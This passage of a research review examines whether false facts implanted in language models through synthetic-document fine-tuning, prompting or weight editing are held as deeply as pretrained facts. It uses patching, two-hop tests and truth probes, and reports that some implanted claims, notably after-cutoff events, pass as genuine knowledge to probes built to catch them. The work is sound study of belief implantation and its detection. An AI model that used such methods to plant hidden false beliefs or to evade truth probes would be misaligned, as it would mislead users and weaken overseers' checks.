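Jang and colleagues copied the hidden state just before the answer from a successful sentence prompt into a failing list prompt, to test whether that state was sufficient to restore the answer. Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. They also copied the state in the opposite direction to test whether the original was necessary, and accuracy fell from 99.7% to 2.3%. A state from a question about a different country's capital worked almost as well in the list prompt, and so did one from a question about a currency. The copied state therefore supplied a general cue for retrieval, and the capital itself came from the weights.

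A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if an answer needs two components together, restoring only one has no effect. This is a counterexample to the claim in *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, that such a result means the relevant information is elsewhere. Conversely, when either of two components can produce the answer, disabling one may make little difference because the other takes over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which a backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

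The patch also must not contain the answer, because inserting the hidden state for A into a question whose answer is A would prove nothing. In a two-hop question, inserting the hidden state for the bridge entity is a fairer test because the model still has to look up the second fact.

### Four predictions

Each behavioural signature suggests something to look for inside the model:

| Signature | Prediction for a shallow implant | Measurement | Natural comparison | Result against shallowness | Also expected for rare pretrained facts? |
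|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reversal | a prompt that names B does not bring up A | readability of A at each layer, compared with random names | a fact that pretraining text gave only from A to B | A stands out from random names, even if the model does not say it | yes |
| combination | the bridge becomes readable, but the second lookup does not start, or starts only after a patch | readability of the bridge and the answer by layer, then a patch with a natural state for the bridge | a natural first fact that leads to the same bridge and second fact | the model answers without a patch as often as it does for the natural fact | yes, except that the bridge should not read as an older entity |
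| slow learning | possibly none, or a smaller margin or larger weight change | margin over the best wrong answer, and the size of the weight change | a natural fact that the model recalls equally often | the margin is as large as for the natural fact | yes for the margin; researchers can rarely isolate the weight change |
| hallucination | similar entities drift, while the implanted fact itself may look normal | drift of old entities between copies from before and after training | the same entities after training only on known facts | related answers change only where the fact implies that they should | no comparable measurement |

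The reversal prediction extends Ma and colleagues' one-layer result, in which a reversed question makes the right answer no more likely than any wrong one. In a deeper model, the prompt "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is" would make Daphne Barrington no more readable at any layer than any other invented name.

If Barrington became readable in the middle layers but not in later ones, the model would have a stored link that does not reach the output. That would count against the knowledge being shallow in the sense of having only one available route. It would not show that the model stores the fact once for both directions, since measurements by Coda-Forno and colleagues point to separate entries even when reversal succeeds.

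A flat readout would be weak evidence of when the model learned the fact, because an obscure pretrained fact that appeared in the text in only one order should produce the same result. Readability also varies among natural facts that a model recalls equally well, as Mehri and Schütze found, so one comparison fact would not be enough.

### Second lookups that start too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) provide a template for the combination test in *Hopping Too Late*. They gave six Llama and Pythia models questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and discarded any question a model could answer with the song or the word "performer" left out. They then compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

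Using Patchscopes, they looked for John Lennon, the bridge entity, at the end of "Imagine", and for Yoko Ono at the end of the whole prompt. The figures for the failed questions are the most revealing:

| | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge readable at the end of its description | 46% to 75% | 41% to 78% |
| Answer readable at the end of the prompt | 71% to 86% | 33% to 65% |
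| Average layer where the bridge first appears (Llama 3 8B) | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Average layer where the answer first appears (Llama 3 8B) | 13.5 | 17.2 |

When the models failed, they still identified the bridge about as often as when they succeeded, but Llama 3 8B did so about three layers later. By then, the remaining layers may have been unable to do the second lookup. To test this, Biran and colleagues used a form of activation patching they call back-patching. They took a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it at the same token in an earlier layer, and let the model continue from there. This gives the model another pass through layers that can look up facts, without adding outside information.

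Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. This count is generous because it includes every question that at least one choice of layers corrected, and a model with 32 layers has almost 500 choices. In at least a third of the failed questions, the answer was readable somewhere at the end of the prompt, so the second lookup had apparently started and something else went wrong.

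*Back Attention* (2025) supports the same account. When a model extracted information about the bridge at layer 28, only layers 28 to 31 could use it, and the model tended to output the bridge instead of the answer.

All of these facts came from pretraining. A readable bridge followed by a late second lookup is therefore a sign that the model failed a two-hop question, and is not enough to show that it learned either fact during fine-tuning.

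Researchers could adapt the test to implanted facts by teaching a model that a fictional person, Lena Hart, is a citizen of Japan, then asking who her country's head of state is. They could compare the result with the same question about an obscure real person whose Japanese citizenship the model can already state. Both questions use Japan as the bridge and require the same second fact, so only the first fact differs.

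Keeping the bridge the same matters because models combine some natural facts far better than others. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, found that the best models combined 80% of fact pairs when the bridge was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. An implanted birth year would therefore look much shallower than a natural fact about a country.

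The test should also use only two-hop questions. In *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the expected order held for two-hop questions but broke down in longer chains. For four-hop questions, Llama 3 8B's final answer was readable at the end of the prompt by layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity wasn't readable at the subject until layer 5.6. A missing or late bridge in a long chain would therefore be hard to interpret.

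### Bridges that the second lookup cannot read

Shi has come closest to running the combination test on implanted facts. Shi taught changed facts, such as a person's new country of citizenship, to models with seven or eight billion parameters, and asked them 213 two-hop questions that used the new fact as the first step. The models recalled the new facts at least 97% of the time. After plain fine-tuning, they answered about 30% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with 51% to 54% for the same chains with the original facts.

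To see what the bridge had become, Shi compared two hidden states. One was the state $h$ at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge, such as "the country she is a citizen of". The other was the state $e$ that the original model has when it reads the new entity's name in the neutral sentence "This is about Japan". The distance between them was:

$$D = \frac{\lVert h - e \rVert^2}{\lVert e \rVert^2}$$

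A value of zero means the two states are identical. In Qwen 2.5, at the layer where the second lookup finishes reading the bridge, the median distance was 0.70 before training and 0.79 after. The bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions. The model had learned to output "Japan", but in most cases the second lookup still received a state closer to the old country's.

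Shi then replaced the bridge with the natural state for the new entity. On questions phrased as unfinished sentences, this raised Qwen 2.5's accuracy to about 55%, from 21–28% depending on the training method. Inserting an unrelated entity gave at most 20%. A natural bridge was therefore enough to start many of the second lookups.

Shi built a training method that adds a penalty on $D$, so that the bridge comes to resemble the natural state. Models trained this way combined the new facts more often than they had combined their original ones (71% against 54% for Qwen 2.5). The opposite patch, which puts the old entity back into the bridge, cut their accuracy on the unfinished sentences from just over 50% to between 12% and 31%. Patching in both directions therefore gives strong evidence that the bridge matters, and the new method's success shows that a late fact can have a working bridge.

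It is less clear whether the problem is specific to implanted facts. The patch corrected a net 36% to 43% of Qwen 2.5's failures, which is within the 32% to 66% that Biran and colleagues corrected for pretrained facts. These figures aren't properly comparable because back-patching searches many pairs of layers, while Shi's patch supplies the right entity. The missing experiment would apply the same patch to natural questions with the same bridge. Poor bridges would be a general weakness of two-hop reasoning if the patch corrected 40% of failures in both groups, but a property of implanted facts if it corrected 40% of the implanted group's failures and only 10% of the natural group's.

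The test could also count against this kind of shallowness in other ways. If a natural bridge does not help, the problem may be the second fact, which the upper layers may never have learned to use. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests a further check. In their small models, they replaced the bridge with the same entity's state from a different fact. At first this ruined the answer, but the swap began to work later in training, as the models learned to combine facts. If the answer survived such a swap for an implanted fact, the model would be able to use that fact's bridge representation interchangeably with those from its other facts.

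### Slow learning and damage to other facts

Slow learning may leave no detectable trace in the trained model. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* points out that two models can reach similar accuracy through different mixtures of early learning, late learning and forgetting. Enough further training could also remove any difference in margin.

Even a small margin is weak evidence that knowledge is shallow in any of the five senses. The two copies trained on invented capitals had similar margins, although only one could use the list format. Rare pretrained facts probably have small margins too.

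Weight changes are even less useful for comparing fine-tuned knowledge with pretrained knowledge. Researchers can measure the change from fine-tuning by subtracting the weights before it from the weights after it, but they can rarely isolate the change from a single fact learned in pretraining, because each pretraining update combines the effects of many texts. A large change may also reflect only repetitive wording in the fine-tuning documents.

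Tests for hallucination should look at the entities that resemble the implanted one. Kaplan and colleagues measured drift in a model's hidden states for places it already knew after teaching it many new ones. Shi's results suggest that a much smaller amount of new material can also do damage. After Qwen 2.5 was fine-tuned on one case at a time, it still correctly answered 83% of the unrelated questions it had previously got right, but only 42% of those about the same relation for other subjects. The training made 40 passes over a few sentences, so a gentler method might do less harm.

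A researcher who examined only the implanted fact would miss this drift. But drift is also a poor measure of shallowness, because a deeply integrated fact should change some related beliefs. A model that really treats 450°F as the normal temperature for cakes should revise its estimates of how quickly bakery ovens wear out, because that change follows from the fact. If the model also starts to give the wrong temperature for roasting a chicken, which does not follow from the fact, the training has damaged its other knowledge.

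The absence of drift does not rule out damage either. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, behaviour changed long before the hidden states did, so a model could answer questions about old facts wrongly while its representations of those facts still looked intact.

### Which results would separate implanted facts from rare ones

Most of the predictions would also hold for a rare pretrained fact. The model may fail to recall the fact when the question is reversed, the second lookup may start too late, and the margin may be small. Finding these weaknesses in an implanted fact would therefore not show that implantation caused them.

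A bridge that is still represented as an older entity is a more distinctive sign, because most rare facts have no older version. But it indicates only that one fact replaced another, which can also happen during pretraining. When a country changes its leader or a company changes its name, the training text contains both versions. A false implant like the cake temperature should therefore be compared with revised facts of this kind. The test cannot detect an implant about an event after the model's training data ends, because the implant replaces no older answer.

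Drift around similar entities can reveal recent training only to someone who has a copy of the model from before that training. An investigator with just the finished model would have to rely on the combination test, comparing the implanted fact with natural facts that lead to the same bridge. That test could show that the implanted fact is unusually hard to use, but finding out whether the model represents it as untrue, or would give it up in an argument, would take separate measurements.

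## Tests of implanted facts inside and outside the model

Slocum and colleagues tested implanted facts by examining both the model's behaviour and its internal representations. They count a belief as deep if the model uses it in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements. Their definition does not mention reversed recall or latent reasoning, so a fact could pass all their tests and still fail on both.

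### Four classes of claim and three ways to implant them

The researchers wrote 24 false claims and sorted them by how strongly each conflicted with what the model already knew. The model's cutoff is the date its training data ends.

| Class | Number of claims | Example | What the claim conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| after-cutoff event | 5 | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | nothing the model has read |
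| before-cutoff event | 5 | the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | reports of one recent event |
| subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | specialist knowledge |
| egregious | 9 | gravity follows an inverse cube law | basic science or history |

The researchers tried to implant each claim in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways. The first was prompting. A Claude model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions a model reads before a conversation), and the researchers kept the most effective one. The second was direct editing, which used AlphaEdit to change selected weights so that the model links a subject to a new answer, such as cakes to 450°F. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning.

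Direct editing was at a disadvantage because AlphaEdit works on one short association at a time, while each claim came with a long description of its invented world. The researchers had to split each description into single sentences, which often removed the context that connected them.

### Using the claim in related tasks

To test whether a model would use a claim without being reminded of it, the researchers set tasks in which the claim mattered indirectly. For the cake claim, these included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, and making a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from a few assumptions) of what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The baking temperature affects that spending only through how quickly the ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false account or the true one.

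Prompted models and models trained on documents usually followed the false account, though less often for egregious claims, while directly edited models mostly did not. The scores leave out ambiguous responses, so they show which account a model favoured when its response was clear, not how often it used the claim. They are also hard to interpret for events after the training cutoff, because the researchers started from surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and even the original model often found the false version more plausible.

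*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports a less successful case. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. This changed the sentiment of the models' answers to directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in downstream tasks. Training on liberal and conservative conversations did affect a downstream task.

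The two results may differ because the tasks differ. Programming an oven to bake cakes requires choosing a temperature, whereas a bleak view of the gig economy rarely determines how to complete a piece of work. Success on Fermi estimates about one specific claim is therefore poor evidence that documents can change a model's general outlook.

### Defending the claim under challenge

The researchers challenged the models in three ways. They told a model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of debate. Prompted models often gave the claim up, while models trained on documents usually kept it, and many argued back with details from the invented world. The document-trained models were much less likely to keep egregious claims.

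A model could defend a claim because it is role-playing. To check this, the researchers told another model to pretend that the claims were true, then put both models in situations where a false answer would cause real harm. For subtle claims and claims about events before the knowledge cutoff, the pretending model dropped the claim much more often than the model trained on documents.

Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen 3 32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and tried four ways of lengthening its reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens. None consistently reduced belief in the claims, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. They suggest that current training gives models little reason to question their own beliefs. If so, the result reflects how models reason about any belief, implanted or natural.

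The most useful challenge compared implanted facts with natural ones. The researchers gave the fine-tuned model a search tool that returned a detailed account of the truth, and its belief in the implanted claims fell substantially. They then gave the original model search results that supported the false version. For most classes of claim, these results changed the original model's beliefs about as easily as the accurate results had changed the fine-tuned model's. Without this comparison, the implanted claims would have looked unusually easy to overturn.

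### Document variety and plausibility

Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of different prompts used to generate the documents, while keeping the total at 40,000. At the low extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. More variety barely affected answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on tests of wider use, such as Fermi estimates. The model learned all these claims late, so timing can't explain the improvement.

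Models usually came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using a large set for the same number of training steps. But for an egregious claim about programmers' comments, using 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 lowered belief from 80% to 50%.

The credibility of the documents mattered little. Replacing fictional experts with real ones made no difference, and a notice at the top saying the document was false weakened only the egregious claims. The material implanted nothing when the researchers put it in chats and told the model during training to pretend it was true.

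Implanting a false fact worked better when the fact was more plausible to the original model, measured by the probability it gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question ($r^2$ near 0.6 on most tests). *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* similarly suggests that whether a belief holds across contexts depends mostly on its content, not on where it came from.

### Standard truth probes

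A model could say all the right things and still represent the claim as false. Slocum and colleagues looked for this with a truth probe, which calculates from a hidden state $h$ the probability that a statement is true:

$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$$

Here $w$ is the direction in the hidden state that the probe learns, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The experiment had four steps:

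1. They built 200 true and false statements that assign real entities to categories, such as whether a certain company is an airline or a plant.
2. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each statement, in layer 35 of the implanted model, and trained the probe on these states. It also worked on other collections of simple statements.
3. They took two-option questions about each implanted claim and turned each option into a statement. One statement fitted the claim and the other fitted the truth.
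4. They counted a success only when the probe classed the implanted statement as true and the real one as false.

Most claims outside the egregious class passed this test when they were implanted with synthetic documents. The fourth step makes the test fairly demanding, because a probe that classed everything as true would fail.

But prompted models also passed the probe test, although they often gave up the same claims in debate. The probe may therefore detect what a model would currently assert rather than what it would conclude after being challenged. Consistent with this, telling the models to doubt what they had learned lowered the probe's scores more for prompted models than for models trained on documents.

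The scores were only moderate when the statements were ordinary chat answers instead of multiple-choice options. The probe also made many errors on the original model in this format, so it had probably not generalised well.

### Probes trained to catch false implants

A standard probe learns only from ordinary facts, so it could miss a difference specific to implanted ones. For a stricter test, the researchers trained what they call adversarial probes:

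1. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a single Llama 3.1 8B model, using synthetic documents for both, and chose 20 other facts that they did not implant.
2. They set one of the 60 topics aside and trained a probe on layer 15 to separate true from false statements about the other 59.
3. They tested the probe on the topic they had set aside, then repeated the process for every topic.

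The probes correctly classified most of the false implanted facts as false. They misclassified all the after-cutoff events and three of the five before-cutoff events as genuine knowledge.

The true implants are the most important control. A probe could catch false implants by detecting any fact that the model had learned recently or from machine-written text, but it would then misclassify the true implants, which came from the same process. The untouched facts ensure that the probe also works on natural knowledge. When the researchers left the true implants out of the probe's training data, it caught more of the before-cutoff claims, though it still largely failed to detect two of them. The documents evidently leave a trace of their own, and the controls stop the probe from relying on it.

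Even with the controls, the documents about false claims differ from the documents about true ones in ways other than truth. To see what the probe was using, the researchers broke its direction down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a hidden state into many features that are easier to interpret. Some features responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, as expected. One that pointed towards "false" responded to hypothetical physics, such as a baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light. Others that pointed towards "true" responded to what is normal or conventional.

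The features for normality may reflect the wording of the documents, which use words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. A probe could then flag a claim because the documents repeatedly described it as astonishing, whether or not the model disbelieved it. The feature for hypotheticals is harder to explain by wording. The model may store some implanted claims like imagined scenarios, or an inverse cube law may just resemble a thought experiment. Implanting equally strange but true claims, through documents that use words for surprise just as often, would help to separate these explanations.

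Probes should be expected to miss false claims about events after the model's training cutoff, because a model that has never read how an event turned out has little basis for representing a false report of it as false. The probes' failures on the three before-cutoff claims are better evidence of deep implantation, because the training data contradicted those claims, but there are only three of them.

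Slocum and colleagues describe the missed claims as linearly indistinguishable from true statements. Their test shows only that a direction learned from the other 59 topics did not transfer to the topic being tested, and a different direction might still separate the two. They also did not run these probes on the models that had maintained their implanted claims in debate. They used a smaller model with 40 facts implanted at once and no ordinary web pages in its fine-tuning data.

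Testing the probes on common misconceptions would help to show whether the probes detect implantation. Models learn these misconceptions from pretraining text without anyone implanting them. If an adversarial probe also classes them as false, it is detecting claims that conflict with the model's other knowledge, whatever their origin.

### Another way to look for disbelief

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* offers a check that does not use truth probes. Its researchers used a Jacobian lens, which works like the logit lens but first applies a fitted matrix $J_{\ell}$ to convert the hidden state of layer $\ell$ into the form that the last layer uses:

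$$p^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(J_{\ell}\,h^{\ell})\right)$$

Researchers measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the middle layers of Qwen 3 8B as it answered. In the original model, a false claim in the prompt made many such words appear. In models fine-tuned on documents about that claim, the words were about as rare as when a model recalled true facts, though they still appeared in response to other false claims. The result agrees with the standard probes, although a model could register doubt in a form that these words don't capture.

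The study's main aim was to train a single model that would believe any claim placed in a special part of its prompt. After training on ten thousand claims, the model asserted a new claim as its own knowledge on 86% of simple questions, up from 9%. In several tests of wider use, it came close to models trained on documents about a single claim, but it gave way more often when a user pushed back.

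Plausibility had a different effect here. Relative to document training, events after the model's cutoff did worse than other claims, because the model had no earlier knowledge of them and cited the prompt as its source. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward the model for not citing the prompt. This raised the scores, but they warn that it directly optimised their measure of belief, so the model might only have learned to stop citing the prompt.

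### What a truth probe leaves untested

A truth probe reads the model's hidden state after the model has read a complete statement. The statement "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" already contains both the name and the film, so the model might recognise the pair as correct and still be unable to produce the name when given only the film. For the same reason, the probe cannot show whether the model can use the fact in a second lookup, or whether implanting the fact damaged what the model knows about other directors. Passing a truth probe therefore rules out only one meaning of "shallow".

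The Fermi estimates come closer to testing whether models can combine facts, but the models wrote out their reasoning, which removes the difficulty that two-hop questions are designed to measure.

No published study appears to have implanted facts through tens of thousands of varied documents and then compared them with matched natural facts on reversal, latent reasoning and damage to neighbouring facts. Shi came closest on latent reasoning and damage to neighbouring facts, but taught each new fact through one sentence and six paraphrases. Three other results in the same paper help explain why the fine-tuned models combined new facts less often than their original facts.

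Shi took two-hop questions for which Qwen 2.5 7B could already recall both facts, and fine-tuned the model again on the first fact. The training neither added new information nor contradicted what the model knew, yet accuracy fell from 75% to 57%. When the training also made the model's state for the bridge entity, which links the two facts, resemble its natural state for that entity, accuracy rose to 89%. Brief fine-tuning on a few sentences can therefore make even a natural fact harder to use, so a fact need not be false or new for this failure to occur. The rise above the original 75% also suggests that the model's own facts were not stored in their most usable form.

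Another result comes from patching the right bridge into models before and after fine-tuning, using two-hop questions phrased as unfinished sentences:

| Model | Original model with the patch | Fine-tuned models with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68% | 54% to 55% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57% | 35% to 45% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 58% | 45% to 51% |

Shi concludes that fine-tuning leaves the second lookup intact and that only the bridge is wrong. The patch supplied the same bridge in both cases, so the lower scores in the right-hand column suggest that fine-tuning also did some damage elsewhere.

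The third result reverses the ranking of methods. AlphaEdit did badly throughout Slocum and colleagues' tests, but in Shi's it answered 46% to 53% of the two-hop questions and preserved 93% to 99% of the neighbouring and unrelated facts. Plain fine-tuning preserved only 26% to 42% of the neighbours. AlphaEdit lost its advantage when the subject of the edited fact was the unnamed bridge, answering only 2% to 12% of those questions. Shi's edits were single associations, which suit AlphaEdit, while Slocum and colleagues implanted whole narratives. Even allowing for that difference, how deeply a method appears to implant a fact can depend on the measure used.

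Shi also found that the logit lens is a poor way to compare bridges in this setting. For 1,302 natural facts that Qwen 2.5 answered correctly, the right entity was among the lens's top ten words 78% of the time when the model output it, but at most 0.1% of the time when it was the bridge in a two-hop question. An implanted bridge that the lens does not detect may therefore be no different from a natural one.

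### Damage to the model's sense of what is true

Implanting a claim can affect much more than its neighbours. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested this by asking models whether various things were real or fictional. Some were real, some were famous fictions such as Hogwarts, and some were inventions that the model had never seen. The researchers computed:

$$\text{separation} = \bar{p}_{\text{real}} - \bar{p}_{\text{fictional}}$$

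Each term is the average probability the model gave to "real" across 24 real or 24 fictional things. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the model cannot tell real things from fictional ones. Models trained on documents about a single false claim lost much of this ability, although their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning did not change detectably. The model trained to accept claims from its prompt kept most of it.

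A smaller probe study of Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters supports the same conclusion. It implanted three egregious claims, one at a time, and measured the gap between a truth probe's average scores for plainly true and plainly false statements. In the larger model, the gap shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on neutral airline dialogues did not change the original gap, but training on mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75, so false content cannot be the only cause. Training on an unfamiliar kind of text may also shrink the gap.

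The same study conflicts with the idea that implants usually spread to related beliefs. After training on the cake claim, the probe's score for the claim rose 0.53 in the smaller model and 0.38 in the larger one. For statements that the claim makes more probable, the score rose 0.27 in the smaller model but fell 0.02 in the larger one. Only one of the three claims clearly spread to its consequences in the larger model. Each set had only 20 statements, and a probe may miss an inference the model would make if it could write out its reasoning, as it could in the Fermi estimates.

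### Traces of recent training

Two other internal differences can reveal fine-tuning without showing that the knowledge is shallow. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compared models before and after fine-tuning on web pages that had nothing to do with the training material. For each of the first five tokens, the researchers averaged the change in the middle layer's hidden state over 10,000 pages:

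$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(h_j^{\text{after}}(x) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x)\right)$$

Here $j$ is the token's position, $x$ is a page and $N$ is the number of pages. Reading this average with Patchscopes produced words about the training topic, such as "culinary" for the cake claim. Adding the average to the hidden states during generation made the model write text like its training documents. Of the 33 fine-tuned models in the study, 20 had false facts implanted through synthetic documents. An AI investigator given these readings identified specific details of the fine-tuning over 30 times better than one that could only question the models.

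The trace shows that the training documents shared a topic. It appears even on unrelated pages, where the model is not using the implanted fact, so it does not show how well the model can use that fact. It also mostly disappears when the fine-tuning data includes ordinary text. An investigator needs a copy of the original model to compute the difference.

*Fresh in memory* (2025) found that a model's hidden states record when it learned things. The study fine-tuned a model in six stages, then averaged the hidden states for test prompts about the material from each stage. The six averages lay along a straight line in the order of training, and the direction from the fifth to the sixth was enough to put the earlier stages in order. Further tests suggested that position on the line reflects how recently the model had seen the material, and that the model can use this information.

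This is closer to a direct mark of late learning than any of the four behavioural failures. But all six stages were fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show that the line separates fine-tuned facts from pretrained ones. The researchers think that similar methods might recover the order of pretraining data. Recency also differs from shallowness. Slocum and colleagues included true implants partly because a probe that relied on training order would have rejected recently learned truths along with the falsehoods.
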